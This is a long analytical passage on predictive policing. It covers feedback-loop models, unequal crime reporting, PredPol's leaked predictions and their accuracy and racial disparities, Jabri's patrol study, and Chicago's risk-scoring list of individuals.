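Ensign, Friedler and colleagues wanted to know whether the loop needs biased officers or biased records to get started. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, answered this with a model simple enough to allow a proof. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, and the share of each colour is the program's current estimate of that area's share of crime. Each day goes as follows:

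1. The program draws a ball at random and puts it back. The colour decides which area the officer visits.
2. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the program adds a new ball of that area's colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.
4. The next day's draw uses the updated urn.

The officer in this model has no prejudice and finds crime at the true rate, so any distortion comes from the feedback loop between patrol records and forecasts. Ensign and colleagues judge the result by whether each area gets patrols in proportion to its crime.

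Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. The urn still has no tendency to drift towards an even split. If 70% of the balls are red, the officer spends 70% of the time in A, and 70% of the crimes the officer finds are there, which seems to confirm the estimate. The final split depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share of red balls from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

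A long history makes luck less important but preserves any existing bias. In their Oakland experiments, Ensign and colleagues started the urn model with 609 past incidents for one area and 379 for another. If the two areas had equal crime from then on, the model would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first.

Now suppose that the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give B 11/21 of the visits, or 52.4%. If *s* is B's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is B's is

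0.11*s* / [0.11*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)].

From an even split, this comes to 52.4%, which is B's true share of crime. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it also gets 52.4% of the visits, and its slightly higher crime rate applies to a larger share of patrols. The chance that the next new ball is B's then rises to 54.8%. When B has 90% of the balls, the chance is 90.8%. The result is above *s* for every *s* between 0 and 1, so B's share tends to keep growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that it is certain to end at 100%, which leaves the other area with no patrols even though it has almost half the crime.

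The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. With rates as close as 10% and 11%, officers would have to discover tens of billions of crimes before B's share passed 90%, assuming the process starts from an even split and follows its average path.

The feedback loop is faster when the crime rates are further apart or when old records drop out. Both conditions were present in the Oakland experiments. Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's estimates of daily drug crimes, 3.69 and 2.82, for the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Each ball in the model's urn had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate the limited period of records that PredPol uses. They ran the model 1,000 times for 1,000 days each, and it converged on sending all patrols to the higher-crime area.

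### When residents report crime too

Most departments also record incidents that residents report, which come from both areas regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to their urn model and assumed that residents, like officers, reveal crime at its true rate.

Call the lower-crime Oakland area A, with 2.82 crimes a day, and the other B, with 3.69. Give reported and discovered incidents a weight of one half each. Every day, residents' reports then add 1.41 to A's records and 1.845 to B's. The officer's discoveries add another 1.41 to A on days spent in A, or another 1.845 to B on days spent in B. If *x* is the share of patrols that go to A, the urn settles when A's share of the new records is also *x*:

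*x* = (1.41 + 1.41*x*) / [1.41 + 1.845 + 1.41*x* + 1.845(1 − *x*)]

This rearranges to

0.435*x*² − 3.69*x* + 1.41 = 0.

The equation has two solutions, 0.401 and 8.08, but a share cannot exceed 1, so A gets 40.1% of patrols and B gets 59.9%. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get 3.69/6.51, or 56.7%.

Residents' reports keep A in the records even when no officer goes there, so the error stays at about three percentage points instead of growing until every patrol goes to one area. This protection depends on how much weight the reports get. At a weight of one tenth, B would get about 78% of patrols. The feedback loop is therefore much less of a danger for a program that forecasts burglary mainly from victims' calls than for one that forecasts drug crime from officers' discoveries.

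### Correcting for where officers went

Ensign and colleagues correct for the feedback loop by discarding some of the incidents officers discover. After each discovery, the program draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If 90% of patrols go to A, the program drops 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B.

With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the chance that a given day adds a record from A is 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1, or 0.9%. For B it is 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9, or 0.99%. The ratio is 10 to 11, the same as for the true crime rates, even though A gets nine times as many patrols.

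A department can get the same result without throwing records away by weighting each discovered incident by the inverse of the chance that an officer would be there. An incident from A would count as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and an incident from B as 1/0.1, or 10. Statisticians use this method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, for surveys where some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Reported incidents don't need this correction because they don't depend on where the officer went.

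The correction also works without access to a vendor's code, because a department can apply it to the records before the program receives them. Ensign and colleagues tried this with a version of PredPol that used the previous 180 days of incidents. In 300 simulated years without the correction, the share of patrols that each area received swung widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. With the correction, the share fluctuated noisily around the right level.

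A real department would have trouble meeting the correction's conditions. Every area needs some chance of a patrol, because officers discover no incidents to weight in areas they never visit. In the Los Angeles trial, PredPol marked the 20 boxes with the highest rates, so a department using it that way would have to send some patrols elsewhere at random.

The correction also accounts for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. If officers search twice as many people per hour in A as in B, they will find more drugs in A for that reason alone, and the program will still treat the difference as a difference in crime.

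The model also leaves out deterrence. Its crime rates stay fixed regardless of how many officers are present, but a visible patrol may prevent some burglaries that would otherwise have been recorded. That would weaken the feedback loop, or might even reverse it.

Ensign and colleagues' solution assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. They considered this one of their most crucial assumptions, knew of considerable evidence against it, and warned that their solution might not work without it.

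### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested PredPol's defence by giving a similar model only victims' reports. They chose Bogotá, Colombia, because crime reporting had been measured there district by district. The city's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people across 19 urban districts, asking whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of people who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of those victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

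The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched each district's population and victimisation rate. They then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district equalled its reporting rate. They trained one copy of the model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day for 189 days, each copy picked the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime. The researchers repeated the whole exercise 50 times.

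The model given all crimes placed about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model given only reported crimes was far off in some districts. Usaquén had the city's highest victimisation rate, 18%, and its lowest reporting rate, 13%. On average, this model gave it 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126.1% of the number it should have had, or 3.3 too many.

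A square also needed far more crime to become a hot spot in some districts than in others. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported the crime, the minimum averaged 0.73 true crimes a day on the simulation's reduced scale, 2.7 times the 0.27 needed in Kennedy.

The simulation has no patrols, so none of this involves a feedback loop. A department that stops using arrest data can avoid most of the feedback loop and still send officers to the wrong places. This can harm residents in both Kennedy, which gets more police than its crime justifies, and Usaquén, where victims go without protection they need.

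To correct for unreported crime, Akpinar and colleagues divided each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. Most districts got closer to the right number of hot spots, but the model often picked the wrong squares within them, because a district-wide rate cannot show which streets are missing the most records. Correcting for that would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. A simple moving average of past crime had much the same problem as the PredPol-style model, so the errors came more from the data than from the choice of formula.

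*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to look for gaps in crime records by checking whether an area's records are consistent with those of similar areas. It cautions that an unusual pattern does not show how much crime is missing, so an auditor could use the method to decide where to run a survey, but not to correct a forecast.

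It is hard to predict which communities would lose out in an American city. Akpinar and colleagues cite national figures for 2018 in which victims reported 63% of robberies but only 38% of simple assaults. They also cite research in which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender were reported most often, at 44%, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. This contradicts the common assumption that Black neighbourhoods report least. Isaac, however, cites a study covering 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were much less likely to report crimes. The size and even the direction of the error may differ between cities and types of crime.

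Police can also influence whether victims report crimes. Isaac describes a study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. If the extra officers caused the rise, patrols could slightly inflate even the number of reports from victims. Police misconduct may reduce reporting by much more. Another study estimated that emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods fell by 22,200 after officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude.

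### Records from unlawful policing

Counting patrols or surveying victims will not help when the records are false. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson and colleagues identified 13 American jurisdictions where police had used or developed predictive systems around the time that investigators or courts documented corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. In nine, records from the period of misconduct were available to the predictive system. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

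In New Orleans, a 2011 Justice Department report found unlawful stops and arrests, racial disparities, and a failure to investigate violence against women properly. Misconduct like this adds unlawful arrests to police records and leaves out real assaults. In 2012 the city began using Palantir's software to forecast crime. Officials' presentations list police reports, emergency calls and field interview cards among the software's sources, and Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned the data first. City documents described the people the system identified as victims and perpetrators of violence as overwhelmingly young, Black and male, the group that police had disproportionately targeted. The researchers say this match could have other explanations. The city cancelled the contract in 2018 after a public backlash over its secrecy.

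PredPol again defended itself by saying that it relied on victims' reports. Richardson and colleagues reply that officers still decide which reports to investigate and which to record as crimes. In New York, more than 100 retired police captains and other senior officers told researchers that pressure for lower crime figures had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders even went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. If a burglary is never recorded as a complaint, the software cannot take it into account, however carefully the vendor chooses which types of crime to include.

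Misconduct can also discourage people from calling the police. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the Justice Department concluded that the sheriff's treatment of Latino residents had created a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to report crime. Police in Mesa, a city in the county, signed a contract with PredPol in 2016 and shared data with the sheriff's office, but Richardson and colleagues could not confirm that any of the sheriff's records went into the forecasts.

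Small errors in crime records may not matter much to a place-based forecast. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, on what happens when officers' biases affect how they classify crimes. He removed or added between 2% and 20% of the crimes in a data set and checked whether the model's parameters changed noticeably. Wrongly downgrading crimes had to be widespread to make a difference, while wrongly upgrading them made one at 10%. These results are not reassuring where misconduct was routine. Richardson and colleagues report that the Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, though nobody has shown that PredPol used those records.

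Court settlements mostly change what officers do afterward and leave the old records in the database. How long the old records affect the forecasts depends on how much history the program uses. The Los Angeles version of PredPol used one year, so the last pre-reform records would drop out after 12 months. But according to Akpinar and colleagues, the company has suggested using two to five years.

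### Software against hot spot maps in Baltimore

A hot spot map that an analyst draws from skewed police records will be skewed too. Semsar and colleagues ran simulations comparing PredPol with two hot spot maps, using crime records from Baltimore, a largely segregated city with a long history of conflict between police and Black residents. One map was based on the past month of crime and the other on at least a year. Both used kernel density estimation, which spreads each past crime over the area around it and adds up the results, so that the places with the highest totals are the hot spots.

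On the first day, each method assigned officers using all the crimes on record. After that, it could use only the new crimes the simulated police learned about. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance. In half the scenarios, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The researchers also varied the number of officers (40 or 400) and the type of crime (all offences or aggravated assault only), making eight scenarios in all. They ran each one 20 times over 300 simulated days.

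PredPol did well on average. Patrols using it detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In five, it had the smallest gap between the average shares of police that Black and white neighbourhoods received, and in six it had the smallest racial gap after the researchers adjusted for each neighbourhood's crime. On these measures, replacing PredPol with an ordinary hot spot map would often have made patrols less fair.

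The averages hide a change over time, however. On the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six scenarios. PredPol also became less fair in more of the scenarios than either map did on most measures:

| Gap that grew over the 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between individual neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 scenarios | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
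| Racial gap in average share of police | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

On the neighbourhood measures, the one-year map changed most slowly in most scenarios, probably because a few weeks of new records make little difference to a long history. PredPol gives recent crimes more weight, so its forecasts respond faster to what officers have just found. Semsar and colleagues think PredPol could lose its advantage in a longer simulation, but they did not run one because it would have been hard to separate the effects of the feedback loop from changes in the underlying pattern of crime.

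PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when the data covered all crimes. With the all-crime data, most of the neighbourhoods that PredPol over-policed, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, were white. The researchers counted a neighbourhood as over-policed if it had a larger share of the police than of the crime. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations, and all three methods over-policed one of them, Sandtown-Winchester. Lum and Isaac's results for drug crime in Oakland are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in another city with other offences.

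These results also depend on generous assumptions. The simulation treats Baltimore's crime records as a complete list of the city's crimes, although police made those records under the same conditions that critics worry about. It gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which excludes the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá, and it assumes that patrols deter no one. The accuracy measure counts crimes that officers detect, so a method scores higher for finding offences but not for preventing them.

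Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities run this kind of simulation on their own records before adopting a system. They write that Baltimore's police began using predictive tools around 2018 without first running one.

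## PredPol's exposed predictions: outside checks on a private product

The Oakland and Baltimore simulations used researchers' own copies of PredPol's formula, because the company did not publish the predictions it sold to police. In 2020 Gizmodo, a technology news site, found millions of those predictions on the open web. In 2021 Gizmodo and The Markup published the first independent analysis of them.

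### What the reporters obtained

A public page on the Los Angeles police website listed PredPol reporting areas, with links to PredPol's cloud storage, which had no password and held tens of thousands of files for dozens of departments. The reporters downloaded the files in June 2020 and again in January 2021, and ended up with 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. Not all the customers were police. One was using the software to predict oil theft in a Venezuelan oil field, and another to predict protests in Bahrain.

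The reporters kept only American city and county agencies with at least six months of predictions and checked when each had used the product. That left 38 jurisdictions and more than 5.9 million predictions, made between February 2018 and January 2021.

A prediction shows where the software placed a box, but not whether an officer went there. To find out, the reporters filed more than 100 public records requests with 43 agencies, most of which refused to provide any data. Eleven supplied arrest records, eight supplied stop records, and five supplied use-of-force records.

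PredPol's software also logged "dosage", the company's term for officers' visits to the boxes. Nearly every agency refused to release these logs. Many said they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer access the data. Portage, Michigan, released two days of logs out of nearly three years. Plainfield, New Jersey, released far more, but they showed so few visits that the reporters at first assumed the logs were incomplete.

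### Who lived near the boxes

A prediction box is about the size of one block, but the smallest areas with recent census figures on race and income were block groups, which in these jurisdictions averaged 28 blocks and 1,600 residents. The reporters ranked each jurisdiction's block groups by number of predictions and compared the residents of the top 5% with those of the whole jurisdiction. They also calculated a rank correlation between predictions and each demographic group's share of residents. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship.

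| Group | Jurisdictions, out of 38, where its share was higher in the most-targeted block groups | Median correlation with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 0.16 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 0.14 |
| Asian residents | 13 | −0.07 |
| White residents | 8 | −0.26 |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 | 0.27 |
| Households earning over $200,000 | 8 | −0.21 |

The counts are minimums because the reporters allowed for the margin of error in the census estimates. In their best-known finding, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, or 84%. The results are weaker for each group separately. The proportion of Latino residents was higher in only just over half of the jurisdictions, roughly what one would expect if ethnicity and predictions were unrelated. The results for white residents and poor households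 are more consistent. In 28 jurisdictions, the block groups with the fewest predictions had a higher than average share of white residents.

The correlations are weak, so race and income explain only a small part of where the predictions fell. But the differences were large in some places, such as Salisbury, Maryland, where at least 26% of residents in the typical block group were Black, compared with at least 51% in the most-targeted ones. In 22 jurisdictions, more than three-quarters of the public housing sites were in block groups with more predictions than the median.

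The average for a block group could differ from the makeup of the blocks targeted within it, so the reporters repeated the analysis for single blocks. Block-level figures were available only from the 2010 census, so the reporters used only block groups where the population had changed little since then. This left 135 block groups, about 2% of the total. In 89 of them (66%), the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block, compared with about half expected by chance. Among the 46 block groups with a white majority, this was true of 78%. In one mostly white block group in the Northridge area of Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block whose residents were almost all Latino.

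The main analysis may therefore have understated the racial difference, although 2% of block groups is a small and unusually stable sample. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes covered car parks at shopping centres and sports fields, and the analysis attributed those boxes to the well-off white neighbourhoods around them. A box on a car park mostly affects people who drive there, and census figures do not show who they are.

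### Predictions and arrests

In the 11 departments with arrest data, The Markup found no strong correlation between PredPol's predictions and arrests. Police made arrests in the predicted areas at the same rate whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day.

This could mean that officers visited the boxes and made no extra arrests, as PredPol said they should, since the aim was to deter crime. It could also mean that officers ignored the boxes. Only 13 agencies answered the reporters' questions, and 11 had stopped using the software. The police chief in Piscataway, New Jersey, called it a "useless tool". Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never passed the predictions on to individual officers. Without the visit logs, nobody can tell whether the predictions had no effect or officers didn't follow them.

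All 11 departments made more arrests per resident in the most-targeted block groups than in their jurisdictions as a whole. In Salisbury, the rate was nearly seven times as high. The boxes were therefore mostly in places where police were already making arrests, though this would also happen if both followed crime.

The reporters later asked departments whether any arrest had come directly from a prediction, and none could name one. National associations of prosecutors and defence lawyers could not recall such a case going to trial either, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Such arrests may still have happened, because an officer who makes an arrest in a predicted area may have no reason to mention the prediction in the report, and a defendant cannot challenge the use of a forecast that the case file leaves out.

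### PredPol's reply

PredPol said the files "appeared to be" its own. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data erroneous and incomplete, but did not explain what was missing. He said the files for at least 20 departments included "zombie reports", which the company had generated for testing after a department stopped using the product. The reporters had already discarded predictions from outside the periods when they had confirmed a department was using the product.

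MacDonald also said that the police in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts, which duplicated some predictions. The reporters kept the duplicates because the department had received them. At one public housing complex there, the software made 3,276 assault predictions in 614 days, or about five a day. Police made 31 arrests at the complex in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. Many assaults do not lead to an arrest, so these figures cannot show how often the software was wrong. But predicting an assault at the same complex five times a day does not help an officer decide when to go there.

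The exposed files also included nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences in Piscataway, although the company had earlier said that it did not forecast drug crime. MacDonald replied that PredPol told departments to leave out such offences, but that they made their own decisions. A vendor's assurance about which crimes go into a forecast therefore cannot be relied on unless somebody checks the settings each department uses.

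On race and income, MacDonald said the software had no information about who lived in an area, and that if some neighbourhoods got more boxes, it was because people there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". The company's founders had tested an adjustment for racial balance on Indianapolis data, but he said the company had rejected it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

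### Whether unequal targeting means inaccurate or unfair forecasts

MacDonald may be right about the crime reports. If one neighbourhood has more burglaries per resident than another, an accurate forecast will give it more boxes per resident. The 2021 investigation showed that the predictions had a disparate impact, but it could not show whether they were wrong because it did not compare the boxes with crimes in the same places.

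His explanation is also incomplete, because neighbourhoods can differ in how often victims report crimes, as they did in Bogotá. The Markup cites a 2019 Bureau of Justice Statistics report in which white victims were less likely than Black or Hispanic victims to tell the police. Where this holds, a forecast based on reported crimes will exaggerate the share of crime in Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

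Even accurate forecasts could produce unfair patrols, because contact with police has worse consequences for some people than for others. Some cities, including Elgin, Illinois, have "crime-free housing" ordinances, under which police contact over a minor offence can lead to a tenant's eviction, even if the offender was a guest. Extra patrols around rented housing there expose tenants to a risk that homeowners do not face. Elgin's police department was the only one that directly expressed concern to the reporters about the racial and economic disparities.

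### Plainfield and the problem of a tiny target

At the end of their first investigation, the reporters learned from Plainfield officials that the city's sparse visit logs were complete. The department had bought the software and supplied it with data, but had rarely if ever used it to direct patrols. The few recorded visits were coincidences. This made Plainfield a good place to test the forecasts, because patrols could not have prevented the predicted crimes.

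Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield. The Markup excluded the 129 predictions whose boxes officers had visited and compared the other 23,631 with the city's crime reports. It counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the box during the predicted shift. The reporters used boxes of 600 by 600 feet, slightly larger than PredPol's, to allow for imprecise addresses.

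Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than half a percent, matched a crime. For robbery and aggravated assault, which the software grouped together, 32 of 5,722 predictions (0.6%) were correct, compared with 0.1% for burglary. Across all the crime types they covered, the predictions matched 34 of 336 reported crimes, or 10%.

The success rate was bound to be low because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city with just over one relevant crime a day. Even if each of the 336 crimes had fallen in exactly one matching box, it would have been only 1.4%. The rate therefore reflects the number of boxes the department requested as much as how well the software placed them.

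A fairer test asks how many crimes the same number of boxes would have matched if someone had placed them at random. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for roughly 465 of the squares that the reporters used. Police received reports of 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, and each prediction covered a shift of 11.25 hours. If crimes were spread evenly over the day, the chance of a match for one random box would be

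(139 / 297) × (11.25 / 24) × (1 / 465) = 0.00047, or about 0.05%.

At that rate, 5,722 random boxes would match about three crimes. PredPol's boxes matched 20, some of them more than once because predictions overlapped. For burglary, the same calculation gives about four crimes by chance, and PredPol's boxes matched eight, a difference that could easily be luck. The Markup described the software as "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", which is about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

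But random placement is an easy standard to beat, because crime clusters. In a Seattle study that the reporters cite, half of all reported crime over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Boxes placed at random among those blocks would contain about 11 times as many crimes as boxes placed at random across the whole city. That figure benefits from hindsight, since the researchers identified the blocks after the crimes had happened. Still, an analyst with a map of the previous year's robberies could plausibly have matched PredPol in Plainfield. Nobody drew such a map, so the test cannot show whether the software added anything to ordinary crime analysis.

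Ana Lalley, Elgin's police chief, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. When the department raised this with the company, the company warned that the product might not be very effective in places with little crime. Plainfield, with about 54,000 people, paid $20,500 for its first year of the software. Niles, Illinois, has around half as many people and received 231 predictions a day.

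Forecasts that beat chance can still have little practical use. For robbery and assault, Plainfield's officers would have had to cover about 180 boxes for every correct prediction, each for more than 11 hours. The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson told The Markup that such long windows defeated the purpose of putting officers in the right place at the right time. The criminologist David Weisburd was more worried about the wrong predictions, because bad things may happen when police are sent to a place where no crime is about to occur.

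The company's website had given a very different impression of Plainfield. It quoted a sergeant there who described a robbery ten feet from a prediction and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. A captain in the department said he was not familiar with the robbery and did not know how the sergeant had reached that conclusion.

### A change in the settings and its effect on crime

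Plainfield's officers hardly used the boxes, so the city's records cannot show what happens when police do patrol them. Ranae Jabri, an economist, studied this in a larger city that used PredPol. She promised not to name the city, but describes it as having more than a million people, of whom 15–20% were Black, 40–45% white and 25–30% Hispanic. Officers there received 24 boxes per district for the day shift and were told to visit them between calls.

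The software based these boxes on assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, thefts from cars and calls about gunfire until 20 November 2019, when the department added burglaries of homes and businesses. Officers began receiving a new set of boxes under the same title and probably did not notice the change. PredPol's system kept calculating the old set in the background, so Jabri could see where officers would have gone without the change.

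Suppose a street corner ranked 20th in its district for the original crimes on one day in October and again on one day in January. In October it was on the officers' map. In January a street with more house burglaries might have replaced it, so officers would not have been told to patrol the corner even though its risk was much the same. Jabri compared crime in the old-style boxes when officers received them and when they did not. She adjusted for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crimes, the overlap between the two sets and changes over time in each district. The adjustments matter because the boxes that dropped off the map were likely to have had relatively few burglaries.

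Sending a box to officers reduced serious crime (aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and vehicle theft) in it by about three offences per 1,000 boxes, counting each box once per shift. This is a fall of roughly 30% from the average of 9.3. When Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, she found that offences fell by 4.8 from an average of 25.3, so the crimes did not seem to have moved into those boxes.

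These estimates are imprecise. In the most fully adjusted version, the 95% interval runs from almost no effect to nearly six fewer crimes per 1,000 boxes. At 24 boxes a day, a district reaches 1,000 boxes in about six weeks, so the central estimate means about three fewer serious crimes per district in six weeks of day shifts.

The city did not record where its patrol cars went. Jabri points to a rise in calls about gunfire as a sign that officers were in the boxes. Officers may have heard shots themselves, or residents may have been more willing to call when police were nearby. But the estimated rise, about 0.5 to 0.6 calls per 1,000 boxes, is larger than the average of 0.49 for such boxes, which makes it hard to accept as stated.

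She also compared boxes that barely made the map with boxes that barely missed it. She didn't have the PredPol risk scores this required, so she trained a neural network to reconstruct them. The network correctly identified which boxes were on the map about 92% of the time, and she dropped the boxes it got wrong. This method gave a larger fall, of about five crimes per 1,000 boxes. That supports the direction of the main result, but the method assumes that the reconstructed scores predict the map perfectly, which they did not.

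The study is better evidence that patrolling PredPol's boxes prevents crime than anything in the Plainfield or 38-jurisdiction data. It does not show that the software chooses better places than an analyst would, because it compared sending officers to a risky box with not sending them. One would expect a similar fall in crime from hot spot policing with any reasonably good map.

### Who was arrested in the boxes

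Jabri also estimated how many people of each race police would have arrested in the same boxes if they had not been told to patrol them, and compared these estimates with the numbers they did arrest.

For robbery and aggravated assault, arrests of white people fell by 0.34 per 1,000 boxes, from an expected 0.41. Arrests of Black people fell by 0.08, from an expected 0.99, but that change was not statistically significant. With the surrounding boxes included, arrests of white people fell by 0.64, from an expected 0.94, while arrests of Black people rose by 0.47, from an expected 1.95, though that rise was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was significant across the wider area, where chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time, but the evidence for a difference was weaker inside the boxes alone.

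The racial disparity in these arrests therefore grew mainly because police arrested fewer white people. This result does not show that the software caused more arrests of Black people for violent crime. White offenders may have avoided the patrols while others did not, or officers may have treated suspects differently. The arrest records are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Traffic arrests are more worrying, since officers have much more choice about whom to pull over. The racial disparity in these arrests grew because police arrested more Black people, with no clear change for white or Hispanic people. The rise was only marginally significant. Jabri found no racial difference in the effect on arrests for serious property crime.

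These results are compatible with the Los Angeles trial. That trial compared one patrol map with another, so it could not detect a disparity that extra patrols cause wherever police send them.

Jabri's results suggest that deterrence, which the urn model in the previous section left out, can affect the feedback loop. Patrols in this city appear to have reduced the serious crimes that the software used as inputs, which would lower a box's score in later forecasts. Calls about gunfire rose, which would raise the score. Traffic incidents also appeared to rise, but the department did not feed those into PredPol. The strength and even the direction of the loop depend on which records a department includes.

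The study appears to remain a working paper. Jabri circulated the latest full version in March 2023. It has the same main estimates, and Jabri interprets the arrest results as consistent with racially unequal enforcement worsening in the boxes. Because the city is anonymous, other researchers cannot easily repeat the analysis. Jabri planned to extend it to other cities, which would help show whether the results apply elsewhere.

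### Geolitica's closure

PredPol, by then called Geolitica, stopped operating at the end of 2023 without posting a notice of the closure on its website. That August, the chief executive of SoundThinking had told investors that his company was negotiating to acquire parts of the business. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, sells a gunshot detection system and had already bought HunchLab, the software in the Philadelphia trial. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023) quotes a WIRED report that the deal covered Geolitica's staff, patents and customers.

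SoundThinking hired the engineers and moved the customers to its own patrol product, ResourceRouter. It told The Markup that it would use some of Geolitica's algorithms but had not bought any of its crime prediction technology or source code. The Plainfield results therefore don't show how accurate ResourceRouter is, and finding out would require a new test. SoundThinking has since announced that adoption of ResourceRouter more than doubled, and quotes a police commander in South Bend, Indiana, who credits it with reducing violent crime. A customer's endorsement in a press release cannot replace such a test, as the sergeant's quotation from Plainfield shows.

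Geolitica had been moving away from prediction. In a 2022 sales presentation to police in San Ramon, California, it offered three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automatic daily patrol guidance. San Ramon bought the cheapest, which let the department choose its own patrol areas and map where officers had been. A city council that sees only a product's name in a contract may not know whether the service includes forecasts. The digital rights group EFF warns that bundling tools makes this worse, because a city that buys one can end up using several without proper oversight.

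### What an outside auditor would need

Commercial secrecy did not extend to PredPol's mathematics. Johnson, McKenzie and Wong, in *Predictive Policing* (2024), reconstruct the method from the founders' papers and the company's patent, and consider it easier to examine than products that rely more on machine learning. The secret parts were the predictions, the settings and the records of what police did with them. An auditor of a product like PredPol would need at least:

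- *every forecast*, with its date, shift, crime type and risk score, including boxes that ranked just too low for the map
- *the settings each department chose*, which would have revealed the drug predictions in Piscataway and the duplicate shifts in Jacksonville
- *crime reports that note who discovered the incident*, since Plainfield's did not distinguish between reports from the public and from officers on patrol
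- *patrol logs* showing when officers entered and left each box
- *stops, searches, arrests and uses of force*, with their time and place and the race of the person involved, including encounters in which officers found nothing

If a product learns its own rules from many kinds of data, the auditor would also need to run the model to see which inputs most affect its scores.

In *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*, Purves and Jenkins (2023) note that some patrol products already track how long officers spend in an area, and that a department could use this data to answer complaints about too much or too little policing. They add that adopting such software may not be ethically acceptable if vendors and police cannot meet the framework's standards.

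The logs are useful only if they are accurate and someone keeps them. The Los Angeles police's inspector general found that officers' recorded visits lasted less than a minute at most locations, but more than an hour at some. Departments can also lose access to records when a subscription ends, as many PredPol customers said they had, or when a product is sold, as with HunchLab. A contract needs to give the department its own copy of the forecasts and logs that an auditor can read after the subscription ends or the vendor closes.

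## Chicago and Los Angeles: lists of high-risk people and the inspectors general who reviewed them

Police in Chicago and Los Angeles kept risk scores on named people for much of the 2010s. Unlike a prediction box, which expires at the end of a shift, a person's score stays on file until somebody recalculates or deletes it. Chicago used a statistical model to produce the scores, while analysts in Los Angeles assigned points based on case files. Each city had an inspector general with access to the police's internal records, so the public knows more about these two programmes than about most others that make predictions about individuals.

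### How Chicago turned an arrest record into a score

Chicago's Strategic Subject List grew out of research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos on how gun violence concentrates within social networks. Miles Wernick and his team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, and the police department received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it through six versions.

Version 1 estimated a person's risk of being murdered from two counts, the number of homicide victims who had been arrested with that person and the number who had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. The model looked back five years and gave recent arrests more weight. Each additional link to a victim raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. A man who had never been violent could rank near the top if people arrested with him had later been killed.

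Later versions relied on the person's own record. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, a data set covering arrests from August 2012 to July 2016, gives scores from 0 to 500 based on eight attributes:

- times the person had been shot
- times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- age at the latest arrest
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
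- drug arrests
- gang affiliation
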